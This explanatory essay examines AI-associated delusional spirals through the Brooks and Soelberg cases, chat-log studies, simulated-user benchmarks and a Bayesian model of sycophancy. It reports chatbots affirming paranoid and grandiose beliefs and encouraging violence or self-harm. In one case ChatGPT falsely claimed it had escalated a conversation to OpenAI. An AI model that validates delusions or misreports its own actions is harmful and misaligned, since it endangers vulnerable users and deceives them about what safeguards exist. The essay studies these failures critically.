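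He began to doubt his discoveries when the agencies did not reply. He then described them to Gemini, Google's chatbot, which put the chance that they were real at "extremely low (approaching 0%)". When he confronted ChatGPT, it first defended the story, then admitted that it had "reinforced a narrative that felt airtight". Tech Justice Law Project presents this admission as a sign that the product and OpenAI knew what was happening to him. It is weak evidence of that, because a chatbot that agrees with its user would probably agree with the user's accusations too.

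### What the transcript shows about the model

*An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025), published in Fortune, reports Adler's finding that ChatGPT also made false claims about its own abilities. Once Brooks had realised what was going on, he asked ChatGPT to alert OpenAI. It replied that it was escalating the conversation for review, and later that it had submitted "multiple critical flags", though it had no ability to do either. Its claims were so insistent that Adler, who had worked at OpenAI for four years, asked the company whether it had added the feature since he left. OpenAI confirmed that it had not. Brooks also wrote to OpenAI's human support staff, who sent him largely generic replies, including advice on personalisation settings.

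Adler ran the transcript through classifiers (programs that label text automatically) that OpenAI had built with MIT researchers and released to the public. According to Futurism, more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages to Brooks showed "unwavering agreement", and more than 90% affirmed that he was unique. Adler criticized OpenAI for having the tools to detect the problem as it happened but not connecting them to its other safety systems.

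Brooks started with a question about pi, so this was not misuse. The complaint concerns GPT-4o, which means he was almost certainly talking to GG, a version OpenAI knew was sycophantic. OpenAI told Nolan that the exchanges involved an earlier version of ChatGPT and that it had since improved how the chatbot responds to people in distress.

Gemini's answer doesn't settle where the tendency lay, because Gemini read a fresh description while ChatGPT was replying after weeks of its own praise. A new ChatGPT conversation might have given Brooks the same verdict as Gemini, and Gemini might have endorsed his ideas too if it had been continuing the old conversation. The episode does show that Brooks would accept a correction from outside the conversation. Another user, James, had spent $900 on a computer to free a supposedly sentient ChatGPT from OpenAI. He told Michigan Public that he realized what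 had happened to him a few paragraphs into the newspaper's article about Brooks.

### Stein-Erik Soelberg

Much less is known about the case with the worst outcome. In early August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old former technology worker, killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in the house they shared in Greenwich, Connecticut, according to police. Officials ruled the deaths a homicide and a suicide.

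Soelberg had posted several hours of video on YouTube in which he scrolls through his conversations with ChatGPT. In the Associated Press report *OpenAI, Microsoft face wrongful death lawsuit over ‘paranoid delusions’*, Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay (2025) write that the videos show the chatbot telling him he is not mentally ill, agreeing that people are conspiring against him and saying he has been chosen for a divine purpose. They also report that it affirmed his beliefs that a printer in the house was a surveillance device, that his mother was monitoring him, and that she and a friend had tried to drug him through his car's vents.

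Adams's estate sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft in December 2025. The lawsuit alleges that ChatGPT taught Soelberg to trust nobody but itself, told him that names on soda cans were threats, and never suggested that he speak to a mental health professional. It also alleges that OpenAI had instructed the model not to challenge false premises. OpenAI called the situation heartbreaking and said it would review the filings, but did not say whether the allegations were true.

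The chats that Soelberg made public contain no discussion of killing his mother or himself. According to the lawsuit, OpenAI has refused to give the estate the full history. The public evidence shows that ChatGPT confirmed a paranoid man's beliefs about his mother and that he later killed her, but it leaves open whether the confirmation made the killing more likely. The missing conversations might point either way, since they could show the chatbot trying to calm him or a plan that he had kept out of his videos.

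Brooks mostly harmed himself and his reputation. Adams, according to the lawsuit, had never used ChatGPT, so the argument that adults are responsible for the advice they follow doesn't apply to her.

### Nineteen chat logs

Single cases reach the public because they are dramatic. For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) collected logs from 19 users, totaling 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, and looked for what the logs had in common.

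Some of the users answered a survey that ran from September 2025 to January 2026 and sought volunteers who felt a chatbot had harmed them. Others came through journalists or through the Human Line Project, a support group Brooks helped found. The team left out logs that it could not process, that were not in English, or that showed no sign of delusion. Of the messages whose model is known, 81% involved GPT-4o and about 12% involved GPT-5.

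Five of the researchers read samples of the logs and drafted 53 codes, or types of message, which the team refined to 28. Examples include a chatbot claiming to have feelings and a user expressing a wish to die. An AI model, Gemini 3 Flash, then read every message along with the three before it and scored how well each code fitted. The team checked 560 of its decisions by hand and agreed with 77.9% of them.

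Chatbots claimed or implied that they were sentient in 21.2% of their messages, and 15.5% of users' messages showed delusional thinking. In 37.5% of their messages, chatbots ascribed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas. One user was told that an insight would become "multibillion-dollar IP". The paper puts the overall share of sycophantic chatbot messages at more than 80% in one place and more than 70% in another. Both figures sound worse than they are, because one of the six behaviors counted as sycophancy is restating what the user has just said, which good listeners also do.

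The annotating model also found more matches than human raters did. It found a match in 49 of 280 randomly drawn messages, while the majority of human raters found a match in 25. The published rates are probably too high, and some codes are much less reliable than others.

For messages about suicide and violence, two researchers read everything the model had flagged and kept only those they agreed on.

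| The chatbot's response | After suicidal thoughts (69 messages) | After thoughts of violence (82 messages) |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledged the feelings | 66.2% | 59.6% |
| Discouraged the act | 56.4% | 16.7% |
| Encouraged or helped with it | 9.9% | 33.3% |

A single response could do more than one of these things. (Elsewhere the paper puts encouragement of violence at 17%, but that is also its figure for discouragement, and its introduction also puts encouragement at one third.) One user threatened to kill people at an AI company. The chatbot suggested trying something else first and, if the user still wanted to kill them afterwards, doing it as "retribution incarnate". A user who believed they had to kill OpenAI employees, apparently the same person, died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

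The contrast between the columns is interesting because developers train and test models for conversations about suicide. When a user has violent thoughts inside a delusion, where the imagined victims are persecutors, the model may treat those thoughts more like a story to continue. This is a guess, and 82 messages from a handful of people are too few to test it.

After either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation ran more than twice as long on average as after other messages. When a user expressed such interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express it within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim sentience. Moore and colleagues caution that the link between romantic talk and longer conversations could run either way. Talk of love might keep people in a conversation, or people who are already absorbed might be more likely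 to talk of love.

A larger problem is that everyone in the study had reported harm, and logs had to show signs of delusion to be included. There was no comparison group. If chatbots ascribed grand significance just as often to amateur inventors who chatted for months and came to no harm, the 37.5% would describe GPT-4o's usual behaviour without explaining anyone's delusion. A few people also dominate the collection, with one user's log supplying 31% of all the messages. The study shows in detail how chatbots behave once a spiral is under way, but it cannot show how often their behaviour starts one.

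### Who was leading whom

Because the same logs record the order of events, they offer some evidence about the direction of influence between chatbot and user. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026), by an overlapping team, labelled each message by whether it endorsed a delusion. The chatbots endorsed delusions in 28.6% of their messages and the users in 15.3% of theirs. The researchers then tested how well earlier endorsements predicted later ones.

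Their model has four channels of influence: the user on the chatbot, the chatbot on the user, and each on itself. Every delusional message gives its channels a push, which then fades by a constant proportion with each turn. The chance that the next message endorses a delusion depends on the pushes that have not yet faded:

log-odds of endorsement = baseline + β₁z₁ + β₂z₂

The two terms represent the other party's influence and the speaker's own. Each z is a running total of past delusional messages in that channel, with older messages counting for less, and β is the weight given to that total. Small influences can accumulate because a new one can arrive before the last has faded.

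| Influence | Strength (β) | Turns until half has faded | Average accumulated push |
|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User on self | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot on itself | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

Users influenced the chatbot strongly but briefly. Three turns after a single delusional message, the user's influence on the chatbot has dropped from 5.68 to about 0.06, and the chatbot's influence on the user from 1.25 to about 0.09. The largest average in the last column is the chatbot's influence on itself, 1.09, which roughly triples the odds that its next message endorses a delusion. The other three averages are too uncertain to rank.

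Sycophancy makes a chatbot agree with the user, but a chatbot that has endorsed a delusion also tends to keep agreeing with its own earlier text. If that happened in Brooks's case too, it helps to explain why he could ask for 50 reality checks without getting an accurate answer. His conversation already contained hundreds of pages of the wrong answer. Nolan reports that Adler wants chatbots to nudge people into starting new conversations, which would remove much of that text.

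Mehta and colleagues also fitted a version of their model in which chatbots had no influence on users and only echoed their delusions. This version fitted the logs much worse. The result is evidence against a pure echo, but the team acknowledges that predicting a message doesn't prove what caused it. Something outside the logs could affect both the user and the chatbot in the same way. For example, a sleepless night might make a user write wilder messages for hours, and the chatbot's replies would then predict the user's next message without having caused it. The labels also describe what people typed, and someone can type a belief without holding it firmly.

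### How common it is

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that around 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users and 0.01% of messages show possible signs of an emergency related to psychosis or mania, according to Santa Clara University's overview of chatbot psychosis. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users at the time, so this was about 560,000 people. Michigan Public notes that the figure could not be checked independently.

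The number includes everyone who shows signs of psychosis or mania while using ChatGPT, even those who were ill before they first used it and those whom the chatbot answered well. In any group of 800 million adults, some will be manic or psychotic in a given week. Finding out whether ChatGPT adds to their number would require the rate among similar people who don't use it, or the rates before and after a change of model. OpenAI is in a good position to make the second comparison, since it replaced GPT-4o's default version twice in April 2025 alone.

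Scott Alexander (2025), in *In Search Of AI Psychosis*, tried to estimate new cases instead. Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, asked his readers to take a survey without telling them its subject, and 4,156 did. They reported whether any of their family, co-workers or 100 closest friends had shown signs of psychosis linked to AI. He assumed each respondent was reporting on about 150 people, or 623,400 in all. Respondents described 77 cases, about one in 8,000, which he rounded to one in 10,000 a year.

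The method is rough, but he tested it by asking the same readers how many people close to them were identical twins or were called Michael. Their answers gave rates close to the true ones. This supports the arithmetic more than the diagnosis, because people can know a friend's name more easily than a friend's state of mind.

Alexander could classify 60 of the cases from readers' descriptions.

| What the reader described | Cases |
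|---|---|
| Already had a psychotic illness | 19 |
| No psychosis before, but a major risk factor, such as drug use or an obsession with conspiracy theories | 19 |
| No known risk factor, and now holding odd beliefs but otherwise mostly normal | 16 |
| No known risk factor, and now fully psychotic | 6 |

Only the last group, a tenth of the total, fits the popular image of a chatbot driving a healthy person mad. Counting only those cases gives a rate of about one in 100,000 a year. "No known risk factor" means that the reader mentioned none, so the true number could be lower. It could also be higher, because some people hide their delusions from their friends, as Brooks partly did.

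Clinicians have only begun to document these cases. Olsen and colleagues searched psychiatrists' case notes in Denmark and, as Moore and colleagues summarise it, found 38 patients for whom a chatbot may have played a harmful role. Unlike newspaper stories, these notes come from clinicians who examined the patient. But the search could find only people who already had a psychiatrist, and only if someone had mentioned the chatbot and a clinician had recorded it. The study is good evidence that chatbots can be involved in the problems of people who are already ill, but weak evidence about anyone else. Case reports, including one that Pierre and colleagues published in 2025, describe psychosis in people with no history of it, but each covers a single patient.

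### Whether they were already ill

A sceptic could argue that these people would have fallen ill anyway and happened to be using a chatbot when they did. Nearly two thirds of Alexander's cases had an earlier illness or an obvious risk factor, and the Adams lawsuit itself describes Soelberg as already unstable when he came to GPT-4o. John Torous, a psychiatrist at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, told Time that he did not think a chatbot was likely to induce psychosis without some other risk factor, though people might not know they had one.

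That is probably right for some cases, but as a general answer it conflates the causes of an illness, a belief and an act.

Chatbots could do a good deal of harm even if Torous is right, because a risk factor is not yet an illness. If one person in fifty carries a hidden vulnerability and most of them never have an episode, then whatever sets off an episode has made a difference. Alexander suggests that the excitement of a delusion might keep people awake, and that lack of sleep can bring on mania in those prone to it, which produces more delusion. Mehta and colleagues note that many healthy people hold a few delusional ideas, so clinicians look at how convinced, preoccupied and distressed a person is. Three hundred hours in three weeks indicates strong preoccupation. The claim that chatbots only affect the vulnerable also becomes circular if every new psychosis counts as proof of a hidden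 vulnerability, because no case could then count against it.

An illness does not determine what a patient's beliefs will be about. Psychiatrists were describing patients who felt that a machine was controlling them as early as 1919, and radio and television later supplied material for delusions without being blamed for the disorder, a history sceptics cite to show that chatbots are nothing new. Unlike a television, though, ChatGPT could answer Soelberg's questions about his own printer and his own mother with replies that fitted his fears, so he could test a suspicion and have it confirmed. Even if the chatbot played no part in causing his paranoia, it may have greatly increased his confidence in that particular belief. However, a paranoid man living with his mother might have come to suspect her without any help.

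The link between ChatGPT and the user's actions is clearer for Brooks than for Soelberg. Being excitable or short of sleep doesn't explain why Brooks, a recruiter, contacted the National Institute of Standards and Technology, among other bodies. ChatGPT supplied the claim about encryption, the reason to warn people and part of the wording of his emails. It is hard to imagine him sending them after the same three weeks if the model's replies in the first few days had stated that his mathematics didn't work. There is no such chain for Soelberg's killing of his mother. ChatGPT confirmed a belief he held, but the public chats never mention the violent act.

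Brooks's case is also hard to reconcile with the objection as a whole. He says he had no history of mental illness, and the complaint states the same, though neither is a medical record. He recovered from the belief quickly once outside sources contradicted it. Alexander compares spirals with *folie à deux*, a rare condition in which a psychotic person's delusion takes hold in someone who lives with them and sees few other people. Separating the two usually cures the second person, whose belief depended on the first. Brooks's recovery looks more like that than like the course of a psychotic illness of his own. The comparison is imperfect, since a chatbot has no delusion to pass on until a conversation produces one.

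Taylor, a clinician, makes a more modest claim in University of Michigan Medical School's *AI and psychosis* that covers both kinds of user. People who take their paranoid ideas to a chatbot and tell no one else could end up worse off than if they had faced those ideas without it. This claim about the course of an illness, whatever started it, is the one that matters for step 5 of the argument. Step 5 requires only that fewer people would have acted as they did if the model had been less ready to agree, which could be true even if all of them were already ill.

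## Testing how much comes from the model: simulated users and a Bayesian model

ChatGPT and Gemini gave Brooks opposite verdicts on his mathematics, but they had received different input, so the comparison couldn't show how much of the difference came from the models. Researchers can avoid this problem by scripting or simulating a user with growing delusions and testing several models with that user. If two models receive the same messages and one confirms the delusion in 60% of its replies while the other does so in 5%, the user's words can't explain the gap.

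The gap can understate what the models contribute. If every chatbot confirmed the delusion equally often, there would be no gap, even though a better chatbot might have refused. The result also holds only for the kind of user tested, and a different kind of user can produce a different ranking.

Researchers keep the simulated user constant to different degrees. A script keeps the user's words identical in every conversation, but a scripted user never reacts to the chatbot's replies. An AI model playing a character does react, which is more lifelike, but its messages change with the replies, so only the character stays the same.

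### Identical messages, different replies

In the strictest test so far, *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues, 2026) sent the same 30 scripted messages to 15 models, one for each day of an invented month. The user begins with stress at work and a question about online tracking. By day 12 he wonders whether algorithms are shaping his co-workers' opinions, and he later develops psychotic ideas involving AI itself. Four trained psychology students rated each reply on a four-point scale, from taking the questions at face value to consistently treating them as possible symptoms.

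| Model | First day it raised a possible mental health problem | Days it advised stepping away from chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3 | 28 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 | 23 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6 | 24 |
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 7 | 0 |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 14 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 21 | 9 |
| GPT-4o | 22 | 1 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5, Opus 4, Opus 3 | 22, 24, 26 | 1, 5, 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26 | 2 |
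| Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Never | 0 |

Claude Opus 4.5 raised the possibility of illness within five messages, while four other models never did so in 30. Those four responded to the user's decline by becoming more supportive. The two GPT-5.1 models identified the problem fairly early but never suggested a break from the chatbot, an important step when the chatbot has become part of the delusion.

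Reacting earlier is not always better. On day 3 the user had only described a bad night and a worry about being watched through his devices, and Sterna and colleagues consider Claude Haiku 4.5's reaction premature. The script also makes the later days artificial. After a model tells the user to see a professional, he sends his next message as if nothing had happened, so from then on the test measures how the model treats someone who ignores it. Each model also had only one conversation.

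Real delusional spirals run much longer than 30 messages, and the model's previous replies become part of what it reads. *“AI Psychosis” in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of this history by giving five models the same earlier conversation. One researcher played "Lee", a depressed and withdrawn man who comes to believe that reality is a computer simulation, in a 116-turn conversation with an early version of GPT-5. The team then presented this conversation to each model as its own and added a new message from Lee. They tested every model with all 116 turns before the new message, with 50 turns and with none.

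The new messages covered 16 situations, such as Lee planning to cut off his family or hide his beliefs from his psychiatrist. Human raters scored the replies from 0 to 3 on four risky behaviours, such as accepting the delusion as true, and four protective ones, such as referring Lee to outside help. The raters didn't know which model had written each reply.

| Model | Risk | Safety | Effect of a longer history |
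|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.91 | 0.33 | Risk was already 1.65 with no history |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.60 | 0.64 | Risk rose from 0.90 to 2.08 |
| GPT-4o | 1.51 | 0.37 | Risk rose from 0.77 to 2.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.26 | 2.41 | Safety rose from 1.96 to 2.79 after 50 turns, then fell to 2.47 |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 0.12 | 2.35 | Safety rose from 1.71 to 2.71 after 50 turns |

The same history made some models worse and others better. GPT-4o and Gemini took up the story where it had stopped, while Claude and GPT-5.2 treated it as evidence that Lee was unwell. A brief test would have missed most of this. With no history, GPT-4o denied having any consciousness, and after 116 turns it told Lee it was an emergent mind. (This was the original GPT-4o of May 2024, not one of the more flattering versions of 2025.)

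In one message, Lee proposes to stop taking his psychiatric medication, which resembles the medicine case at the start of this subject. Every model advised him to talk to whoever prescribed it. But GPT-4o agreed that the drugs were dulling his perception of the simulation and suggested keeping a log of what he perceived without them. Gemini, after 50 turns, urged him to keep taking them to protect his ability to catalogue glitches. Both gave the right advice but left his false belief in place. Nicholls and colleagues think such advice is fragile, because it is reasonable for someone to act on a delusion that has just been confirmed.

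They also scored praise separately from acceptance of the delusion. Praise was low in all five models, did not rise and fall with the risky behaviours, and was absent from several of the most harmful replies. The more dangerous part of sycophancy here was answering as though the user's premise were true, rather than the compliments that made ChatGPT's April 2025 update conspicuous.

Because the models started from an existing conversation, the test can't show whether Claude would have let it get that far. The test is closer to a company replacing a model in the middle of someone's long chat.

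### Users who answer back

*AI Induced Psychosis* (Tim Hua, 2025) was an early test in which the simulated user reacted to the chatbot's replies. It was a side project that took ten days and cost about $100. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote nine characters: three who believed they had made a scientific discovery, three who believed the world was simulated and three with other delusions. Grok-4 played each character for 12 messages with each of 11 models, then graded the models' replies.

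DeepSeek-V3 did worst. When one character talked about jumping off a peak to see whether he would fly, it encouraged him to jump. On average, GPT-4o pushed back about as much as DeepSeek-V3, but it began to resist as the characters' plans became dangerous. GPT-5 was clearly better than GPT-4o, and Claude 4 Sonnet and Kimi K2 also did well.

Claude 4 Sonnet did well with Hua's characters but badly on Spiral-Bench, whose simulated user is an overeager seeker of hidden truths. In the 30-day script, it never raised the possibility of illness. Hua guesses that his characters, who had lost jobs or marriages, showed the model familiar signs of distress. A chatbot can evidently have a stable tendency to resist one kind of deluded user and an equally stable tendency to go along with another, a difference that a single safety ranking hides.

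Aquilina and colleagues dealt with part of the problem by using a control. They had Claude Opus 4.6 recombine details from 40 case reports into 30 characters, and another model played each character in 16-turn conversations that moved from small talk to self-harm or thoughts of harming others. Each character had two versions, one distressed and deluded and the other, the control, only distressed. Using six chatbots and eight ways of prompting them, this produced 4,200 conversations.

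The choice of model predicted unsafe replies better than anything else the team varied. GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed delusions far less often than the other four models. As expected, this gap disappeared when the simulated users were only distressed, since they had no delusion to confirm. A more informative measure is how often a model pointed users to help in the final turns. OLMo-3-7B, a small open model, did so in 37.2% of these turns when the user was only distressed and in 8.3% when the user was also deluded. GPT-5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama-3.3-70B did so more often with deluded users than with those who were only distressed.

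When asked to rate the user's distress before replying, the weak models all noticed it about as often with a delusion as without. Long runs of replies that accepted the user's premise were associated with fewer interventions when the user was deluded and slightly more when the user was only distressed. Comforting words were associated with the same modest drop in interventions in both cases. This agrees with the result for Lee, though the two teams used different models, raters and delusions.

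Instructions can change the behaviour to some extent. Telling the weaker models to check for delusions and then plan a response made them confirm delusions less often, but OLMo failed to notice 80% of the delusional messages. In *AI Psychosis*, Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues (2026) looked at how simulated conversations developed. Delusional language tended to build up, but much less so when they adjusted the chatbot's replies to a running score of how delusional the user sounded. They held the user's side as constant as is possible with a user who reacts to the chatbot, so this suggests that the replies affected the course of the conversation.

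*Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025), a study from MIT, covered addiction, anorexia, depression, homicide, psychosis and suicide. According to Wong's Atlantic article, *The Chatbot-Delusion Crisis*, the researchers started from 18 publicly reported cases and simulated more than 2,000 scenarios with chatbots playing the users. Albrecht, who has a background in psychology, checked a random sample for plausibility, and another AI model sorted all the conversations into types of harm. Nicholls and colleagues, reviewing this and similar work, conclude that models handle psychosis and mania worse than other problems and have more trouble with hints than with open statements of crisis. Because the MIT scenarios are all based on cases in which a chatbot reportedly made things worse, they illustrate what can go wrong but can't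 be used to estimate how often it does.

### Whether newer models are safer

OpenAI's and Anthropic's models improved a good deal. GPT-5.2 reversed GPT-4o's scores with Lee, and all three Claude 4.5 models raised the possibility of illness within a week, whereas earlier Claude models took three weeks or more. Nicholls and colleagues conclude that companies can prevent this kind of harm. In *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User to Test Chatbot Safety*, Nicholls told 404 Media that the progress is evidence of what is technically feasible.

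The improvement is uneven. Gemini 3.1 Pro took 26 days to detect what its predecessors never did, and Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro did not do well with Lee, though they came out within weeks of the two models that did. Even within one company, newer models were not reliably better. GPT-5 did well with Hua's characters in August 2025 but went along with Lee for 116 turns in September.

The strongest reason for doubt comes from real conversations. In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) replaced the simulated user with 589 conversation histories from 18 people who had experienced delusions and harm, and asked each model to write the next reply. Newer and larger models were not reliably better, and every model family showed substantial rates of the behaviours the team was looking for. When a user expressed suicidal thoughts, models failed to discourage self-harm 30.0% of the time,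 and this rose to 41.1% when the team added 350 earlier messages.

This seems to conflict with the finding that a longer history makes the best models safer. Some of the conflict may come from averaging over many models or counting a wider range of behaviours. Developers may also have trained their models to recognise obvious delusions. Lee's messages pack textbook symptoms into a short space, while real users can go for hundreds of messages without saying anything so recognisable. If this training explains the conflict, the progress is real but smaller than the tests with invented users suggest.

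### What a simulated user cannot show

A simulated user has no beliefs to change. It can type that it now feels certain, but it was instructed to deteriorate, and in most of these studies it would have done so whatever the chatbot wrote. The tests therefore measure the first half of the argument, what a model writes to a given person, and provide almost no evidence about whether that person believes it or acts on it. Clinicians haven't settled this either. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026), a review of the clinical question, still treats a causal link between chatbots and psychosis as unproven.

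Simulated users also write differently from some real ones. One reader of *AI Induced Psychosis* objected that Hua's characters send several perfectly spelled sentences at a time, while people in the real transcripts the reader had seen mostly type "yes" or "okay". Others replied that they do write to chatbots in paragraphs. The objection matters because a user who contributes little leaves the chatbot to develop the story, and a test with talkative users would mostly miss this.

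AI graders also make errors. Hua used Grok-4 as both the user and the judge, so any blind spot in Grok-4 affected both roles. Aquilina and colleagues checked their AI judge against people and found good agreement on safety (0.72 to 0.82, where 1 is perfect) but poor to middling agreement on empathy. They also repeated the analysis with a different judge and reached the same conclusions. The grading therefore probably didn't cause the large differences between models, especially since human raters found similar ones with Lee, but small differences are less reliable.

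It is easier to grade whether a chatbot pushes back than whether it helps the user. Kimi K2 gave the bluntest rejections in Hua's test, but the therapy manual he consulted advises against confronting patients. Claude Haiku 4.5 dismissed users' feelings more often than GPT-5.5 did. A person who feels dismissed may move to a chatbot that agrees with them.

Most tests also reach the models through a programming interface (API) rather than the apps people use, which add their own instructions and safeguards. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, compared the API with the apps in 56 conversations of 20 turns. Their results differed between the two, as Nicholls and colleagues report, and one model's safety behaviour reversed when they tested it again two months later. A company may have changed a model without notice since it was tested, so earlier results may no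 longer apply.

### A user who reasons perfectly

Researchers can't ethically talk real people into delusions, but they can model mathematically how a chatbot's agreement would change someone's beliefs. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) does this for an ideal Bayesian, a user who makes no reasoning errors and revises each belief exactly as much as the new evidence warrants under probability theory. If even this user can spiral into delusion, then neither illness nor gullibility is necessary for it to happen.

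The user is unsure about a yes-or-no question, such as whether vaccines are safe. The model assumes they are safe. Each round of conversation has four steps.

1. The user voices an opinion. If she is 70% confident that vaccines are dangerous, there is a 70% chance that she says so.
2. The bot looks up two facts, which might be two news reports. Because vaccines are safe, each report has a 60% chance of favouring "safe" and a 40% chance of favouring "dangerous". If vaccines were dangerous, the chances would be the other way round.
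3. The bot picks something to tell her. An impartial bot picks one of the two reports at random. A sycophantic bot picks whatever best supports the opinion she has just voiced.
4. The user updates her belief and the next round begins.

A report favouring "dangerous" is 60% likely if vaccines are dangerous and 40% likely if they are safe, so it should multiply her odds on "dangerous" by 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 1.5. A report favouring "safe" should divide them by 1.5. The reports' combined effect therefore depends only on the difference between the number favouring "dangerous" and the number favouring "safe".

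| Reports for "dangerous" minus reports for "safe" | Odds on "dangerous" | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
| 3 | 3.4 to 1 | 77% |
| 6 | 11.4 to 1 | 92% |
| 11 | 86.5 to 1 | 98.9% |
| 12 | 129.7 to 1 | 99.2% |

Chandra and colleagues count a conversation as a catastrophic spiral if the simulated user passes 99% confidence in the false belief within 100 rounds. To reach that level, she must receive 12 more reports for the belief than against it.

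An impartial bot gives her evidence for "dangerous" 40% of the time, so the lead usually moves towards the truth. The chance that the lead ever reaches 12 in the wrong direction is (0.4 ÷ 0.6)¹², or less than 1%.

When she says vaccines are dangerous, a bot that always flatters but never lies can support her unless both reports favour "safe", which happens 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the time. It therefore gives her a report favouring "dangerous" 64% of the time. When she says they are safe, it has to give her such a report only if both favour "dangerous", which happens 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of the time.

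At the start she voices each opinion half the time, and the average of 64% and 16% is 40%, exactly the impartial bot's rate. The flatterer gives her no worse a mix of evidence at first. The trouble is that the mix now depends on what she believes:

chance of a report favouring "dangerous" = 0.16 + 0.48 × her confidence in "dangerous"

This passes 50% once her confidence exceeds about 71%. A lead of three reports, which can easily arise by chance, puts her at 77%. From there the bot is more likely to push her further into the false belief than to bring her back, and the push gets stronger as her confidence grows. If the bot flatters in only half its replies, the turning point rises to about 92%, or a lead of six.

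Every report is true, and her only mistake is that she still weighs each one as if it were a random sample of the evidence.

### Bots that invent and users who know

Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations for each level of sycophancy, from a bot that never flatters to one that always does. They compared bots that could invent facts with bots that could only select true ones. They also compared a naive user, who assumes the bot is impartial, with an informed user, who knows it may be a flatterer and, as the conversation goes on, estimates how often it flatters.

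| | The bot may invent facts | The bot reports only true facts |
|---|---|---|
| Naive user | Spirals become more common with more flattery, up to half of all conversations | Fewer spirals, but more than with an impartial bot even at 10% flattery |
| Informed user | Far fewer spirals, but more than with an impartial bot when 10% to 50% of replies flatter | Fewer than for a naive user, but more than with an impartial bot from 20% flattery upwards |

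A bot that always flatters and may invent anything gives the naive user no information about vaccines, so half of the conversations end in the false belief and half in the true one. To separate the effect of flattery from that of unreliability, the team added a bot that made up random facts regardless of the user's opinion. This bot also led the naive user to the false belief, but less often at every level than the flattering bot did.

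The informed user quickly detects extreme flattery because the bot's replies match her opinions too well, so her risk falls again once flattery passes 60%. A bot that selects true facts is harder to detect and more dangerous to her. Making chatbots more accurate and warning people about flattery therefore both help, but even together they don't remove the effect. The team compares this with a known result in economics, in which a prosecutor who chooses what evidence to gather can raise a judge's conviction rate even though the judge knows the strategy.

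The bot in this model chooses between two reports and mentions one that agrees with the user if there is one. It isn't trying to persuade her. It has no knowledge of whether vaccines are safe, no preferred answer, and no plan beyond the current reply. If she changes her mind, it supports the new opinion just as readily. The delusion comes from repeating this rule with a user who learns from the replies. It doesn't require anything like Yudkowsky's planner, which works out what to say to bring about a result.

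In the Bayesian model, the user starts with no leaning for the bot to reflect, which also answers the objection that sycophancy only reflects what the user brings. Whether she ends up deluded depends on chance in the first few rounds, and the bot's rule turns a small early lead into near-certainty. As in the tests with simulated users, only the bot changes. Here the outcome is the user's belief and not just the bot's reply, although neither the user nor the bot is real.

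### How far the assumptions matter

Real delusions rarely start as an even choice between two answers. Brooks, for example, did not start out thinking it 50% likely that he could break the world's encryption. If the user instead starts by giving the false belief one chance in a thousand, she needs a lead of 29 reports instead of 12. She also voices the sensible opinion almost always, so the truthful flatterer gives her evidence against it only about 16% of the time, and flattery helps to keep her right. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that a more sceptical starting point makes spirals rarer at every level of sycophancy, though in their simulations it did not change the comparison between bots.

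The model is therefore better at explaining how a suspicion that a user already takes seriously grows stronger than where an outlandish one comes from. People often raise ideas they don't believe to see how a chatbot will respond. If the sceptical user raised the outlandish idea in every round out of curiosity, the truthful flatterer would support it 64% of the time whatever she thought, giving her a net gain of about 28 supporting reports per 100 rounds. Her confidence in the idea would pass 99% after roughly 100 rounds. Real chatbots can also supply the idea themselves. Grok and Gemini added new delusional content when talking with Lee, which the modelled bot can't do because it only comments on a question the user already has.

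The modelled user also hears only from the bot. Suppose she is nearly certain of the false belief, and each round also brings one report from elsewhere, as informative as the bot's but chosen at random. Per 100 rounds, the always-flattering truthful bot moves her toward the false belief by the equivalent of about 28 reports and the outside source moves her back by about 20, so she stays deluded. Two outside sources would outweigh this bot, and one would outweigh a bot that flatters half the time. These figures extend the worked example and aren't results from the paper, but they suggest that isolation matters about as much as sycophancy. They also assume she listens to outsiders, which she may not. Gemini told Lee that his family would try to "fix" him and that this would threaten them both, and a user who believes such a claim will discount evidence that could correct her.

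Treating each reply as fresh evidence gives the bot's replies too much weight. In a real conversation, many replies repeat the same point in new words, and a perfect reasoner would count that point only once. Ordinary people may well count it more than once, since repetition alone can make a claim feel better supported, but then the spiral depends partly on a human failing that the model was meant to leave out.

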